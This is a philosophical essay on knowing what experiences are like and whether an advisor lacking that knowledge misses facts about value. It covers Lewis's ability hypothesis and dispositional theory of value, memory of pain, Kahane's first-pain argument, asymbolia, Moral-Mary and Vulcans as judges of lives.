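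Perhaps the accounts describe different things. Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, starts from Stoljar's two readings of "Mary knows what it is like", on which she knows either an answer to a question or an experience. Propositional knowledge is the natural account of knowing the answer, so acquaintance and Lewis's abilities are rival accounts only of knowing the experience. The propositional view and whichever of those two is correct are then both partly right.

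Knowing what an experience is like could involve both acquaintance and abilities if, as Conee allowed, Lewis's abilities preserve the knowledge afterwards. On this view, you know the taste of Vegemite while eating it by being aware of it, and a week later you know it because you can imagine, remember and recognize it. Cath calls the claim about later knowledge the retention hypothesis. He doesn't decide whether Conee or Lewis is right about what the knowledge consists in during the experience, because the hypothesis is plausible either way. For example, if knowing the taste is having the abilities, then keeping the knowledge is trivially a matter of keeping them.

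Grzankowski and Tye say something very similar. Grzankowski expected Marmite to taste salty and beefy, but it didn't. They think he is still acquainted with the taste when he isn't eating Marmite, because he can recall and imagine it. But people who have forgotten the taste of a sweet they loved as children are no longer acquainted with that taste, even if they remember that the sweet was good.

The abilities need careful description. Cath gives the example of Eric, an American whose Australian friends mislead him into imagining Vegemite as a sweet spread that tastes rather like liquorice. He can imagine eating Vegemite, but not accurately. Being able to imagine or remember *that* Vegemite is salty and a bit like soy sauce is not enough either, since anyone could learn this from a friend. The first mouthful gives a person the ability to bring the taste itself back to mind. On Cath's account,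 bringing it back to mind means having an imaginative experience that shares some felt qualities with the real one, and the accuracy of the imagining depends partly on how many it shares.

The ability to remember, in this sense, also differs from remembering an event. Somebody may remember scraping the dark spread across toast years ago but be unable to recall its taste, while somebody else may be able to recall the taste at will without remembering any occasion on which they ate it. Barbara Montero (2020) named this second kind of remembering "qualitative memory". Similarly, recognizing a smell doesn't depend on being able to say what it is. You may walk into a friend's flat and find a cooking smell familiar before you realize that it is nutmeg.

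Someone with all these abilities may still not know what it is like to eat Vegemite. Marianna, for example, had the abilities but was wrong about what color the sky looks. Cath thinks that the person must also be disposed to judge, when they imagine or taste Vegemite, that *this* is what eating it is like.

### Labour pain

Montero thinks that some of this knowledge cannot be retained at all. She remembers that labour pains hurt, but writes, "I can't remember what they felt like". In her view, people can call up the look of red with their eyes closed, but nobody can call up the feeling of pain, and the same may be true of hunger, heat and cold. She grants that we recognize a pain when it returns, but holds that a person who can only recognize pain doesn't know what it is like unless they are in pain. If so, a woman who has given birth three times knew what labour was like each time and then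 forgot.

Cath accepts for the sake of argument that we can't imagine or remember pain, but he thinks we could still know what it is like. People with aphantasia can't form good mental images, and some can't picture their mother's face. They still recognize her and aren't surprised by how she looks when she walks in, so it is natural to say they know what it is like to see her. Cath thinks that no single ability is necessary in every context, and that how many we require before saying someone knows depends on what we care about at the time.

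Montero's claim that we forget the feeling of pain is doubtful. Coninx (2020), in *Pain, Amnesia, and Qualitative Memory*, observes that Montero relies mainly on her own introspection, and that introspection varies. Coninx says she cannot call up the taste of cheesecake at will, but gets at least a glimpse of stinging cold when she dreams of waves of snow. A review published in 2000 indicates that women can vividly recall labour pain when they watch a videotape of their own labour. Another study from the same year found that women's ratings of the intensity of their labour pain were fairly consistent over time, while the words they chose to describe its character varied substantially. Montero took the variation in words as a sign that they had forgotten the feeling. But Coninx points out that the words came from a standard questionnaire about the sensory, emotional and evaluative aspects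 of pain, and that Montero distinguishes all of these from the basic "ouch" she says we forget.

Coninx, Ling and McCarroll report in *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia* that philosophers still dispute whether all pains share any such basic quality. They propose that remembering how pain feels is a matter of degree. One person may recall where a pain was and how sharp it was, another how unbearable it was, and a third very little without a strong cue. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, which consists largely of people's reports and was mostly collected to answer other questions. On this reading, Montero is probably right about some people and some pains.

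### The advisor who lived a life long ago

If acquaintance requires a current experience, it ends when the experience does. An ideal advisor who has lived several lives is then acquainted with none of them when she compares them, and her comparison depends on what she has retained. Having lived a life is therefore not enough to qualify her to judge it, since she might have lost what it was like, as an adult might forget the taste of a childhood sweet. This may help to explain why Mill required more of his competent judges than past experience of both pleasures. A judge who has lost the capacity for one of them may also have lost much of her ability to imagine it.

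The advisor may lose the ability to imagine some experiences but not others. Suppose Montero is right, and the advisor has lived one life full of music and another full of music and migraines. She can call up the music from both lives whenever she likes, but not the migraines. If she judges the lives by what she can bring back to mind, they will seem more alike than they were. She can correct for this by remembering that the migraines were agonizing, but she could have got that kind of knowledge from a report. Being able to recognize a migraine wouldn't help her much either, because she could use this ability only by having another one. Cath similarly says that in ordinary choices, the ability to imagine an experience matters most when a person is deciding whether to have it again.

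Campbell stipulates that the advisor's recall is accurate, but this may create a problem if accurate recall is itself painful. Imagining the taste of a medicine is less unpleasant than tasting it, because the imagined taste shares only some of the felt qualities of the real one. If accuracy depends on sharing these qualities, then the more accurately the advisor recalls a life of severe pain, the more it will hurt her. With perfect recall she would in effect live the life again, and her pain might then affect her opinion of it.

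## If it is an ability, does an advisor without it miss any fact about value?

Suppose Lewis and Nemirow were right that knowing what an experience is like consists in abilities, and consider a small question about somebody's good. Durian is a Southeast Asian fruit with creamy flesh and a smell that people often compare to rotting onions. Ben has never eaten it and wonders whether he should. His advisor, Anna, has never eaten it either and can't imagine the taste, but she has complete third-person data about Ben, the fruit and everyone who has ever tried it. The following argument seems to show that she is missing nothing:

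1. Evaluative facts, which are facts about what is good, bad, better or worse, are facts. If trying durian would be good for Ben, then it is a fact that it would be.
2. On the ability hypothesis, someone who knows everything about an experience except what it is like lacks abilities but no facts.
3. Anna knows everything about eating durian except what it is like.
4. So Anna lacks no fact about whether trying durian would be good for Ben.

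The same reasoning would apply to whole lives. An advisor could then know how good every life is without knowing what any of them is like, and it would be irrelevant whether she had lived them all, as some philosophers require.

### Having the information and having the answer

Some philosophers would reject the argument at the start because they deny that there are evaluative facts. Michael Smith surveys their positions in his part of a 1989 symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer and prescriptivists such as R. M. Hare deny that moral judgements express beliefs. If judgements about Ben's good are similar, Anna could have all the facts and still have made no judgement, because judging would also require her to take up some attitude. J. L. Mackie thought that moral judgements do express beliefs but that all of them are false,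 so on his view there are no moral facts for anyone to miss.

Others think that goodness is a further property that no science describes. On their view, Anna's data leave out the evaluative facts, but tasting durian would not supply them. Even someone who had eaten it every day for years would need some other way of detecting goodness.

The argument is also weaker than it looks even if there are ordinary, natural facts about value. In Lewis's sense of "information", someone who gives you a three-hundred-digit number has given you all the information about whether it is prime, because a number is prime either in every possible world or in none. You may still have no idea whether it is prime. Similarly, Anna might have all the information about Ben's good but be unable to work out from it what is good for him. Whether she can depends on what makes durian good for Ben.

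### What Lewis thought values were

Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in a 1989 symposium) starts from the idea that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This is only an outline until someone explains what valuing is, who "we" are and which conditions are ideal.

Lewis took valuing to be a desire to desire. A smoker may crave cigarettes but wish he didn't, so he desires them without valuing them. The ideal conditions for valuing something are the fullest possible "imaginative acquaintance" with it. Lewis had in mind people who admire a way of life, such as one free from all custom and loyalty, with little notion of what it would be like. Their admiration is weak evidence that such a life is a value. Lewis thought they should think harder and imagine vividly and thoroughly how things would be. He suggested that if they did this as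 fully as is humanly possible, their valuing would be an infallible guide to value.

Lewis held both that experience teaches no new facts and that the ideal valuer has to imagine things well. A person gets "acquaintance" in his sense by using their imagination, whereas Russell's sense requires direct awareness of the thing. Requiring Lewis's kind of acquaintance fits the ability hypothesis, since being able to imagine an experience is one of the abilities it describes.

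It is less clear what the requirement implies for Ben. If the fullest imaginative acquaintance "humanly possible" means the fullest that Ben can reach by thinking hard, he may never come close to imagining the taste of durian, and the theory would treat his poorly informed reaction as infallible. A more charitable reading includes whatever Ben could imagine if he had tasted the fruit or if a surgeon had given him the ability. But then the ideal valuer has abilities that the actual Ben couldn't get by reflection alone.

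The two theories are consistent because, for Lewis, a value is something towards which we have a certain disposition. Salt is soluble if it would dissolve in water, and a chemist can know that dry salt is soluble. Similarly, it can be a fact now that Ben would value durian if he could imagine it properly. Lewis says his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, which are the kind of facts Anna knows.

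Lewis's theory needs adjusting before it applies to Ben, because it is about values in general and not about what is good for one person. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", and Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, summarizes it as the view that what a person correctly claims to be good is a matter of that person's attitudes. On this reading, when Anna calls durian good, the truth of her claim depends on her own dispositions or those of people like her, and Ben might not share them. To get a theory of what is good for Ben, we have to stipulate that his dispositions are the ones that count.

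### Three people who might need to imagine the taste

It is easy to confuse the person whose response makes durian good for Ben, the person who finds out what that response would be, and the person who acts on the answer.

On the adjusted theory, what matters is Ben's own response under ideal conditions. Those conditions require him to imagine accurately what eating durian is like, so he needs the ability to imagine it. He must also imagine the right taste, because if he imagines jackfruit and mistakes it for durian, his enthusiasm is relevant only to jackfruit. He has less use for Lewis's other abilities, since he doesn't have to recognize durian later. If the taste is too subtle for anyone to imagine accurately after eating it, we could presumably count the response he would have while eating it.

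Only the idealized Ben needs the ability. Trying durian may be good for Ben today even though he does not know how it tastes, just as the salt is soluble even while it is dry.

Anna, the predictor, has to know how Ben would respond, but nothing in Lewis's theory implies that she must respond in the same way or imagine anything. She can look at how people who share Ben's sense of smell, upbringing and fondness for blue cheese have responded to durian. Because her data are complete, she could in principle work out what would happen in his brain if he came to imagine the taste accurately, including whether he would then want to want more of it. Feigl's Martian could make this prediction too.

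Lewis's list of abilities includes predicting your own behaviour by imagination. Anna can predict Ben's behaviour by other means, so the ability would give her a quicker method but no additional result. Real advisors have much patchier data, so imagination may be the best method available to them, but it can also mislead them. An advisor who adores durian might imagine the taste perfectly and recommend it to people who would hate it.

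Anna still has two problems unrelated to taste. Ben will probably never be in ideal conditions, so his actual choices are only indirect evidence of what he would value in them. She also needs to know which of her predictions is the one about his good. If she equated his good with whatever he was most likely to order from a menu, she could predict his orders perfectly and still be wrong about what is good for him. Someone who can imagine the options can find out what they value without a theory of value, by imagining each option thoroughly and seeing how they respond. Lewis regarded this as the standard way of finding out what is valuable. Anna, however, needs the right theory. Lewis offered his as an analytic definition, so perhaps anyone who has the concept of value can work it out, but many philosophers who have the concept disagree with him. If Anna chose the wrong theory, she would need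 better philosophy to correct it, because tasting the options wouldn't show her the mistake.

In some cases, Anna's predictions won't yield a ranking. According to Nolan, Lewis seemed sympathetic to the idea that moral considerations can be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. Suppose that, under ideal conditions, Ben would remain torn between a life of looking after his parents and a life of travelling as a musician. Anna can predict this but can't say which life is better for him. On this theory, there would be no such fact for her to miss.

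That leaves the person the answer is supposed to move. Suppose Anna tells the actual Ben that he would value durian if he could imagine its taste. He may want to try some, but only because he trusts Anna and likes good food in general. He can't yet want durian for the way it tastes, because he lacks the ability to imagine that taste.

Lewis calls his theory internalist because it makes a conceptual connection between value and motivation. The connection is to motivation under ideal conditions, so Ben can believe that durian would be good for him and feel no pull towards it.

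Smith defended a tighter connection between judgement and desire. He argued that when people deliberate, they judge options desirable in order to act on those judgements, and that this would make no sense if the judgements normally left them unmoved. According to Smith, someone who judges an option desirable but does not desire it is therefore irrational, at least to that extent. This includes the people Michael Stocker described as too tired or despairing to pursue a good that they see perfectly well. If Smith is right, a rational Ben will have some desire to try durian as soon as he believes Anna. His imagination would then affect what attracts him about durian but not whether he has any motive to eat it. Smith was not sure whether Lewis's theory secures the kind of internalism he wanted.

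Anna's verdict that durian would be good for Ben could be correct even if she were indifferent to him, though she would then be a poor friend. One might object that she has to be moved before she counts as making an evaluative judgement at all. Smith discusses a distinction, which he thinks Philippa Foot's work forces on us, between recognizing a norm and embracing it. Anyone can learn that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter without caring about replying correctly, and perhaps Anna only recognizes in this detached way that durian would be good for Ben. But Smith's argument is about people deciding what to do themselves, and Anna isn't deciding whether to eat anything.

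The tempting argument is therefore roughly right about Anna, if both of Lewis's theories are true and she knows which prediction to make. But the ability is still relevant to value, because on Lewis's theory of value, the fact Anna knows is about how Ben would respond if he could imagine the taste.

### Why should the ideal valuer imagine anything?

The subject needs to imagine durian only because Lewis made this one of the ideal conditions. Other theories of the same type have different conditions. On Smith's theory, an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. His example is that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is desirable, other things being equal. Smith didn't claim to have shown that there are valid principles of this kind. But if there are, a person could reason correctly from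 the facts about somebody's pain to a desire to help. It is unclear that they would have to imagine the pain to do this, although they might have to imagine it to see why the principle is true.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch challenged the use of any ideal conditions in theories on which our responses make things valuable. He pointed out that we check a watch's batteries before relying on it because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a watch with flat batteries is more likely to be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and this reason for checking the batteries would disappear. Similarly, if Ben's response is what makes durian good or bad for him, it seems arbitrary to ignore the disgust he feels today in favour of a response he would have in other circumstances. Enoch allowed that someone might idealize because they think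 our motivations reliably track independent facts about what we have reason to do, but most philosophers who appeal to ideal conditions don't believe in such facts.

Enoch's challenge is about Ben, but his comparison explains well why Anna should have accurate data. She is like the watch, because Ben's good doesn't depend on what she thinks it is.

Sobel's reply works well in Ben's case. Ben has smelled durian, so he supposes that it tastes of rotting onions. It doesn't, so he is rejecting an imagined fruit, and his rejection is a poor guide to whether the real one would be good for him. The reply also helps to explain why Lewis asked for imagination rather than complete knowledge. Ben could memorize the chemical composition of durian and still be disgusted by a taste it doesn't have.

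Enoch might answer that if only Ben's attitudes matter, his attitude towards the imaginary fruit should matter as much as any other. One could respond that even if being red is just looking red to people, a red tomato has to look red to people with normal eyesight in good light, and this doesn't make redness independent of how things look. The comparison shows that a theory of this type can include ideal conditions without contradicting itself, but not which conditions to choose. We may prefer daylight mainly because people agree about colours in daylight and can tell many of them apart, and a similar convention about value wouldn't give Ben much reason to care what he would want in special circumstances. Sobel's reply gives him a better reason, which is that he wants his desires to be about the real options.

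A more drastic response is to do without ideal conditions. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, rejects two reasons philosophers give for including full information. One is that desires based on false beliefs are irrelevant to well-being. The other concerns desires that a person doesn't have because they lack some true belief. On Murphy's own theory, if Ben has no actual desire that eating durian would satisfy, then eating it does him no good, so neither he nor Anna needs to imagine the taste to settle the matter. Dorsey takes a middle position. He argues that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory, which he thinks both its critics and its defenders have missed, and that subjectivism does require some idealization, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

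Anyone convinced by Enoch's objection therefore has an even stronger case that Anna misses nothing. Of the three, only the subject had to have the ability for there to be a fact about Ben's good, and he needed it only because of the ideal conditions.

### Knowing that durian is good for Ben without knowing why

Anton Tupa reached a similar conclusion about advisors without relying on the ability hypothesis. In his doctoral thesis, *Development and Defense of a Desire-satisfaction Conception of Well-being* (2006), he argued against Sobel that a judge could assess a life flawlessly from propositional knowledge, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. He found it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be "evaluative in any important sense".

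Durian seems a good example for Tupa. One person may love it and another loathe it, although both have eaten it many times and know what it tastes like. If so, knowing what durian tastes like doesn't settle whether eating it is good. An opponent could say that the two people have different experiences, because the pleasantness is part of how durian tastes to the person who loves it.

Tupa's doubt is harder to accept for agony. It would be very strange to know exactly what agony is like and have no opinion about whether it was bad for someone to be in it. A defender of the ability hypothesis might explain this by saying that people who imagine agony accurately can't help being averse to it, and that this aversion needn't involve any extra information. But for Lewis the ideal valuer's responses determine what is valuable, so this explanation makes the ability more important to value, even if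 it adds nothing to what Anna knows.

Another reply to Tupa is that even if Anna can get every verdict right, she still wouldn't know *why* durian is good for Ben. This has some force. A scholar of comedy who has never found anything funny could predict when audiences will laugh and explain each laugh in terms of surprise and timing. She would know that a joke is funny, but it is natural to say that she wouldn't get it.

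It isn't obvious what Anna is supposed to be missing, though. "Why is durian good for Ben?" might mean "What makes it good for him?" Lewis's answer is that Ben would value it under ideal conditions, which Anna knows. Or it might mean "What would he like about it?" Anna knows that he would like the taste, that it is closer to custard than to onions, and which features of it he would praise. If she needs some further fact about the taste to answer the question, the ability hypothesis is false. If she doesn't, defenders of the reply must accept that she lacks no evaluative fact, and that whatever she is missing is the kind of understanding Nemirow identified with abilities. Anyone who feels sure that Anna is missing part of the explanation, and not just a way of appreciating it, has a reason to doubt the ability hypothesis.

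This understanding would matter more if Anna's data were incomplete. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* distinguishes "gold" knowledge of what an experience is like, which is based on acquaintance with one's own experience of that type, from "bronze" knowledge, which is based only on sources such as testimony and books. An advisor who has read soldiers' memoirs may have bronze knowledge of what it is like to go to war, and in many conversations we would say that he knows what it is like. But if he has to advise someone whose situation none of the memoirs cover, he may not be able to tell which details would affect how it felt. A veteran could perhaps imagine the new situation by varying what she remembers. Complete data would remove this advantage, because the advisor would never have to go beyond them.

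People sometimes ask why a life is good because they want a justification for it. Smith contrasts the citizens of Leningrad, who endured a siege for a city they loved, with someone who fights for liberty and justice. He supposes the citizens could accept that they loved Leningrad and not Berlin simply because they grew up there. But he thinks a person who fights for justice can't be content with such an explanation, since they believe justice deserves their devotion. Liking durian seems more like loving Leningrad, and Ben is unlikely to ask whether durian deserves to be liked. If he were choosing a life of fighting for justice, Anna might tell him correctly that he would value that life under ideal conditions, and he could reasonably ask whether he would be right to value it. He probably couldn't answer this by imagining the life vividly, so people who have lived it may be no better placed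 than Anna to tell him.

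## Must one think of an experience from the inside to judge how good or bad it is?

Severe pain is a harder case than durian for anyone who thinks that Anna misses nothing. A woman who touches a hot stove doesn't seem to need a theory of value, or a record of other people's choices, to learn that something bad is happening to her. If feeling pain teaches people that it is bad, Anna may lack a fact about value.

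### Pain for the first time

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, adapts Mary's story to pain. He argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad or of what we have reason to do. According to Mørch's summary in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, the person learns what pain is like, why it is bad and why we shouldn't inflict it on others.

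Kahane aims the argument at internalist theories of practical reason. Roughly, on these theories you have a reason to do something only if it would serve your desires, or if you could come to want to do it by reasoning soundly from the desires you already have. He thinks these theories cannot explain the new knowledge, and that other theories on which value depends on our attitudes or our reasoning face a similar difficulty.

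Suppose Mary has lived in complete safety, or was born unable to feel pain, but knows everything the sciences have to say about it. One can then set out the argument like this:

1. Mary knows what everybody wants, and what they would want if they reasoned well.
2. If an internalist theory is true, these facts determine what reasons people have, so Mary can work out every reason anyone has to avoid pain.
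3. When she burns her hand, she gains normative knowledge about pain that she could not have worked out.
4. So internalist theories are false.

An internalist could say that Mary acquires a new reason when she burns her hand, because she now wants the pain to stop. But she could have predicted that she would want this, and so would have the reason. It would be better to question the third step, using the replies physicalists have given to Jackson. Perhaps Mary gains only an ability, or a new way of thinking about a reason she already knew people had. Kahane suggests that debates in metaethics and the philosophy of mind may be more closely connected than philosophers in either field would like to believe.

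### What could the burn have taught her?

Perhaps Mary learns an evaluative fact that her textbooks left out. She already believed that pain is bad, so the new fact would have to be something like the fact that a feeling like *this* is bad. But if dualists are right, any fact about a feeling like this would be new to her, including the fact that dentists sometimes cause it. So the evaluative fact may be new to her only because it is about the feeling, not because it is about value.

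A physicalist might say instead that Mary already knew the fact and now thinks of it using a phenomenal concept. An internalist can agree. Mary knew that people have a reason to avoid pain, namely that they hate it, and now she can think of what they hate as *this*. But someone in agony already knows which of her feelings is the bad one, whereas Marianna had to go outside to learn which of the colours she had seen was the colour of the sky.

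Another possibility is that Mary gains a better reason to believe what she had only heard from others. Many people would probably describe their first serious pain or grief this way, and it would explain why they feel surer afterwards that such things are bad. It fits Mary less well, because she already had the testimony of everyone who had ever been in pain, along with their brain scans, and doubted none of it. One could object that all this was evidence that people hate pain, not that pain is bad. But then feeling pain must add something the records lack, and we still need to know what it is.

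The most deflationary possibility is that Mary gains a motive and no knowledge. She would then be like the smoker who needed a week on a cancer ward to be moved by the statistics, which would explain why she might be gentler with other people after her accident. But a nurse who has never felt pain, and has spent thirty years relieving it, might feel it for the first time without any change in her motives. She would probably still say that she finally understood what she had been relieving, so she seems to have gained something other than a motive. Lewis would say that she has gained an ability to imagine what her patients feel, and so far nothing rules this out.

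Internalists can also grant that Mary gains knowledge but deny that any of it is normative. She already knew that people have a reason to avoid pain, and now that she knows how pain feels, she can think "people have a reason to avoid *this*". Similarly, if you know that you ought to avoid the man who robbed your neighbour and somebody points him out, you learn whom to avoid but nothing about ethics.

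This reply depends on the knowledge Mary had before the accident. It would fail if someone who had never heard whether people like or dislike pain could learn that it is bad just by feeling it.

### Why do people avoid pain?

Mørch describes such a person, Maya, to make a claim about behaviour rather than value. Maya knows that a certain bodily state goes along with something people call "pain", but she doesn't know that people try to avoid it. Then she steps barefoot on a sharp nail. Mørch thinks that Maya can predict straight away that she, and anyone else who feels this, will try to avoid it in future unless they have some further reason not to. Maya can do this after a single pain, although we normally need repeated observations to discover a regularity.

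To address the suspicion that Maya simply notices herself pulling her foot away, Mørch adds a version in which Maya is fascinated by the study of experience and has trained herself to control her reflexes. She learns what pain is like by touching an electrified wire, and is determined to hold on until somebody turns off the current. She never tries to escape, but she can still infer that she would have tried if she hadn't been so determined.

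Mary, who already knew that people avoid pain, learns why they do. Mørch imagines her thinking, "I now understand why people try to avoid it." This explanation seems unusual because it leaves her with no further question to ask. We can explain the laws of chemistry by the laws of physics, but nobody can tell us why the fundamental laws of physics hold. Once Mary knows that pain feels like this, however, she doesn't wonder why something that feels like this makes people try to avoid it.

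Mørch uses this to build a new version of the knowledge argument. Pain appears to have the power to make people try to avoid it, and to have this power because of how it feels. If it does, nobody can learn this fact without feeling pain. Since one can learn every physical fact without feeling pain, some facts are not physical.

The regularity has to allow for other motives, because people clean their wounds and accept painful punishments. But it doesn't depend on people believing that pain is dangerous, since they take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless.

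Mørch thinks that the ability hypothesis is a weaker reply to this argument than to Jackson's. But Lewis's list already included predicting one's own behaviour, so he could say that Maya is exercising an ability. Evolution might have built the expectation into us, which would explain how she could predict reliably without a fact to base her prediction on. There is evidence that babies expect objects not to act on one another at a distance, possibly without having learned this.

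But that expectation would not make pain explain anything. We find action at a distance surprising, but we can conceive of it and see no reason it should be impossible. We find it much harder to conceive of terrible pain making people want more of it simply because of how it feels. To account for this, a defender of the ability hypothesis would have to add an ability to explain, and Mørch doesn't see what that ability could be without an explanatory fact behind it.

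She makes a similar complaint about phenomenal concepts. Even if thinking about pain involves activating a copy of it, as the quotation theory claims, this wouldn't make pain seem to explain more than its physical description does unless pain itself explained more. She also considers John Perry's case of a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket and realizes that the torn sack is in his own trolley. The thought "I am making the mess" explains why he stops only given his desire not to make a mess. Mary doesn't need to mention any such desire to explain why people avoid pain.

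Mørch claims that if pain has its effects because of how it feels, we can't conceive of it having different effects. Someone who thinks causation is only a matter of which events regularly follow which will deny that pain has its effects because of how it feels. Mørch replies that experience presents pain as powerful, and that we should trust appearances unless we have a reason not to. A physicalist may think the success of physical explanation elsewhere is such a reason.

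People with pain asymbolia present a different problem, because they report feeling pain but have no inclination to avoid it. Mørch accepts Nikola Grahek's conclusion that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the sensation. She therefore restricts her claim to unpleasant pain. The restriction seems reasonable, but it makes the claim sound more like a truism, since we might call a feeling "unpleasant" partly because we try to avoid it. She answers that we can also pick out the feeling as "this", without mentioning avoidance, and that it still seems self-explanatory that people who feel it try to avoid it.

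Even if the argument succeeds, it is not clear that Anna would misjudge anything. Her records wouldn't give her the ultimate explanation of why people avoid pain, but on Lewis's theory of value her verdicts depend only on how people would respond to it, not on why. But if pain is bad because of how it feels, she may be missing what makes it bad.

### Pain that nobody minds

Asymbolia seems at first to support the subjectivist view that the sensation of pain is bad only because we dislike it and want it to stop. Patients with asymbolia feel the sensation but don't mind it, and most philosophers agree that whatever they feel is not bad for them. This suggests that our dislike makes the difference.

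Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, accepts that pain is bad only when someone dislikes it, but rejects the subjectivist conclusion. An objectivist, who thinks that we should want things because they are good and not the other way round, can say that the sensation is neutral and that what is bad is the larger state of having the sensation and disliking it, which Kahane calls suffering. On this view you have a reason to want to get out of the state you are in, whereas on the subjectivist view you have a reason to end your pain because you want it to stop.

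Objectivists and subjectivists differ about future pain and conflicting desires. Someone who now hates the pain in their tooth might not care about the pain they will have next Tuesday. An objectivist can say that this person has a reason to care, while for a subjectivist, whether they have one depends on what happens to motivate them. If a person in agony also wanted the agony to continue, an objectivist could call that desire irrational, but a subjectivist would have to weigh it on equal terms against the person's dislike of the agony.

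But it is mysterious why a neutral sensation and a dislike that is neither good nor bad by itself should add up to something bad. Kahane suggests that the combination is bad because the dislike is itself part of the experience. He points out that sensations are not the only experiences, since we also feel emotions and desires. Suffering can therefore be bad because of how it feels, even if the sensation alone is not bad. Philosophers often assume instead that if the badness of pain lies in how it feels, it must lie in the sensation.

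Some evidence for this comes from a patient whose brain damage had nearly the opposite effect to asymbolia. He reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder that he wanted to avoid, but he couldn't say anything more about its quality, location or intensity. It is hard to say which sensation he disliked, so the simplest description is that he felt the unpleasantness without a definite sensation.

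Kahane also asks whether you could be in exactly the same total experiential state as someone suffering excruciating pain while the state was not bad, or was even intensely enjoyable. He thinks we cannot make sense of this. If he is right, how bad suffering is cannot vary unless the experience varies too. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, point out that this doesn't establish that suffering is bad *because* of how it feels, since two things can vary together without one explaining the other. They find it fair to say that how suffering feels is the best available explanation of why it is bad, and consider the view defensible. They also ask whether the view extends beyond suffering, and what sort of state the felt dislike is.

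This affects what someone could learn from a first pain. Suppose a woman with lifelong asymbolia first felt pain at thirty, when she burned her hand. She would learn what the sensation of pain is like, but presumably not that it is bad, because she wouldn't feel anything bad. So if Mary learns something about value from her burn, it must be because she feels the dislike as well as the sensation.

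Even if suffering is bad because of how it feels, a person may not need to know how it feels to know that it is bad. You can know that the contents of a letter upset your friend without having read it. In the same way, Anna might know that Ben is suffering, and that suffering is bad because of how it feels, without knowing how it feels. She would need some other way of knowing that suffering is bad.

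### Where the principle comes from

Yetter-Chappell and Chappell (2012), in *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics*, compare Mary's ignorance of red with ignorance of this other kind. They begin with G. E. Moore's open question argument. You can say without contradiction that we desire to desire something but it isn't good. So "good" doesn't *mean* "something we desire to desire", and Moore thought any other definition in non-moral terms would fail too. Their example is very close to Lewis's definition of value, which is a reason to doubt that Anna could find the right theory just by thinking about what "value" means.

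Yetter-Chappell and Chappell then describe Moral-Mary, who knows every natural fact but has no moral concepts. Whether she could work out the moral truths if she were given these concepts depends on how rational she is. They think it would not be enough for her to be procedurally rational, meaning that she understands her concepts and never makes a logical mistake. Many moral views are internally coherent, so she could know all the natural facts and still be unable to choose between, say, consequentialism, on which the consequences of acts determine whether they are right, and a theory that puts duties first.

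If Moral-Mary is also substantively rational, she has the correct insights into basic principles. Many philosophers think that if we can know such principles at all, we can know them a priori, without evidence from experience. A substantively rational Moral-Mary could then work them out. But no amount of rationality would help the original Mary work out what red looks like.

Neither knowledge of experiences nor knowledge of values therefore follows from the natural facts by logic and an understanding of the concepts. But an insight into basic principles could bridge the gap for moral knowledge, while it couldn't for knowledge of what it is like to see red. For the same reason, Yetter-Chappell and Chappell think that a familiar argument against physicalism has no moral counterpart. Dualists claim that a fully rational person could conceive of a world physically just like ours but without consciousness.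 But no fully rational person could conceive of a world where cruelty is fine and everything non-moral is just as it is in ours.

Naturalists, who think that moral properties are natural properties, can copy the physicalist's reply to Jackson. Their version, the moral concept strategy, holds that moral and scientific concepts pick out the same properties but are so different that we cannot derive moral truths from scientific ones. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell, who aren't naturalists, call the strategy promising but admit that it is only a sketch. It still needs an account of moral concepts that explains why this derivation is impossible.

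Defenders of the moral concept strategy can also use it to answer Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who imagined a world much like ours whose inhabitants use the word "right" differently. Suppose our praise and blame follow what maximizes happiness, while theirs follow Kant's categorical imperative. We seem to disagree with these people, but if "right" names whatever regulates a community's praise, we are only talking about different things. On the moral concept strategy, the disagreement is real and one side is correct, but we can't see which until we describe the two communities in moral terms, and Anna couldn't tell from complete records of both either.

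This suggests another account of what Mary learns from the burn. To consider whether a feeling like *this* is bad, she needs a concept of the feeling, which she gets from the experience. To see that it is bad, she may need only the insight she had all along. Similarly, people normally have to see red and green to acquire the concepts, but they don't need to run experiments to find out that nothing is red and green all over. On this account, she gains new normative knowledge without discovering a special evaluative fact in her hand. Hedonists who claim that attending to pleasure shows that it is good could say something similar.

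The account also explains why Anna may know a closely related truth without having felt anything like the experience in question. She can consider whether it is bad for people to be in a state they hate because of how it feels, even though she can't consider whether *this* is bad. If she is substantively rational, she can presumably see that it is bad for people to be in such a state. However, someone who had never felt anything unpleasant might not find this principle obvious. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell mention a view of moral concepts that makes the worry more serious. On this view, a moral concept consists partly of its role in guiding action and partly of what it is like to feel things such as guilt and righteous anger.

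### Vulcans as judges

Anna, let us suppose, has never felt severe pain but has at least been disappointed or sad. David Chalmers describes conscious creatures who experience no happiness, suffering, pleasure, pain or other positive or negative affective states, though they may see colours, hear music and have conscious thoughts. He calls them Vulcans, after the species in *Star Trek*, and uses them to argue that a being can matter morally without positive or negative feelings. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that it can't. Neither philosopher asks whether Vulcans would be good judges of other lives, but Vulcans are well suited to testing whether a judge needs only some kind of experience or must have felt good and bad.

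Smithies warns against imagining a Vulcan as Spock, who has some feelings, or as a person whose depression has dulled their feelings without removing them. He also warns against confusing pleasure with bodily pleasure. Fred Feldman described an injured motorcyclist who has taken an anaesthetic so strong that he has no sensations, but who is pleased to have survived. A Vulcan couldn't be pleased to survive. According to Smithies, it couldn't feel an emotion or a desire either, because these feelings are also pleasant or unpleasant.

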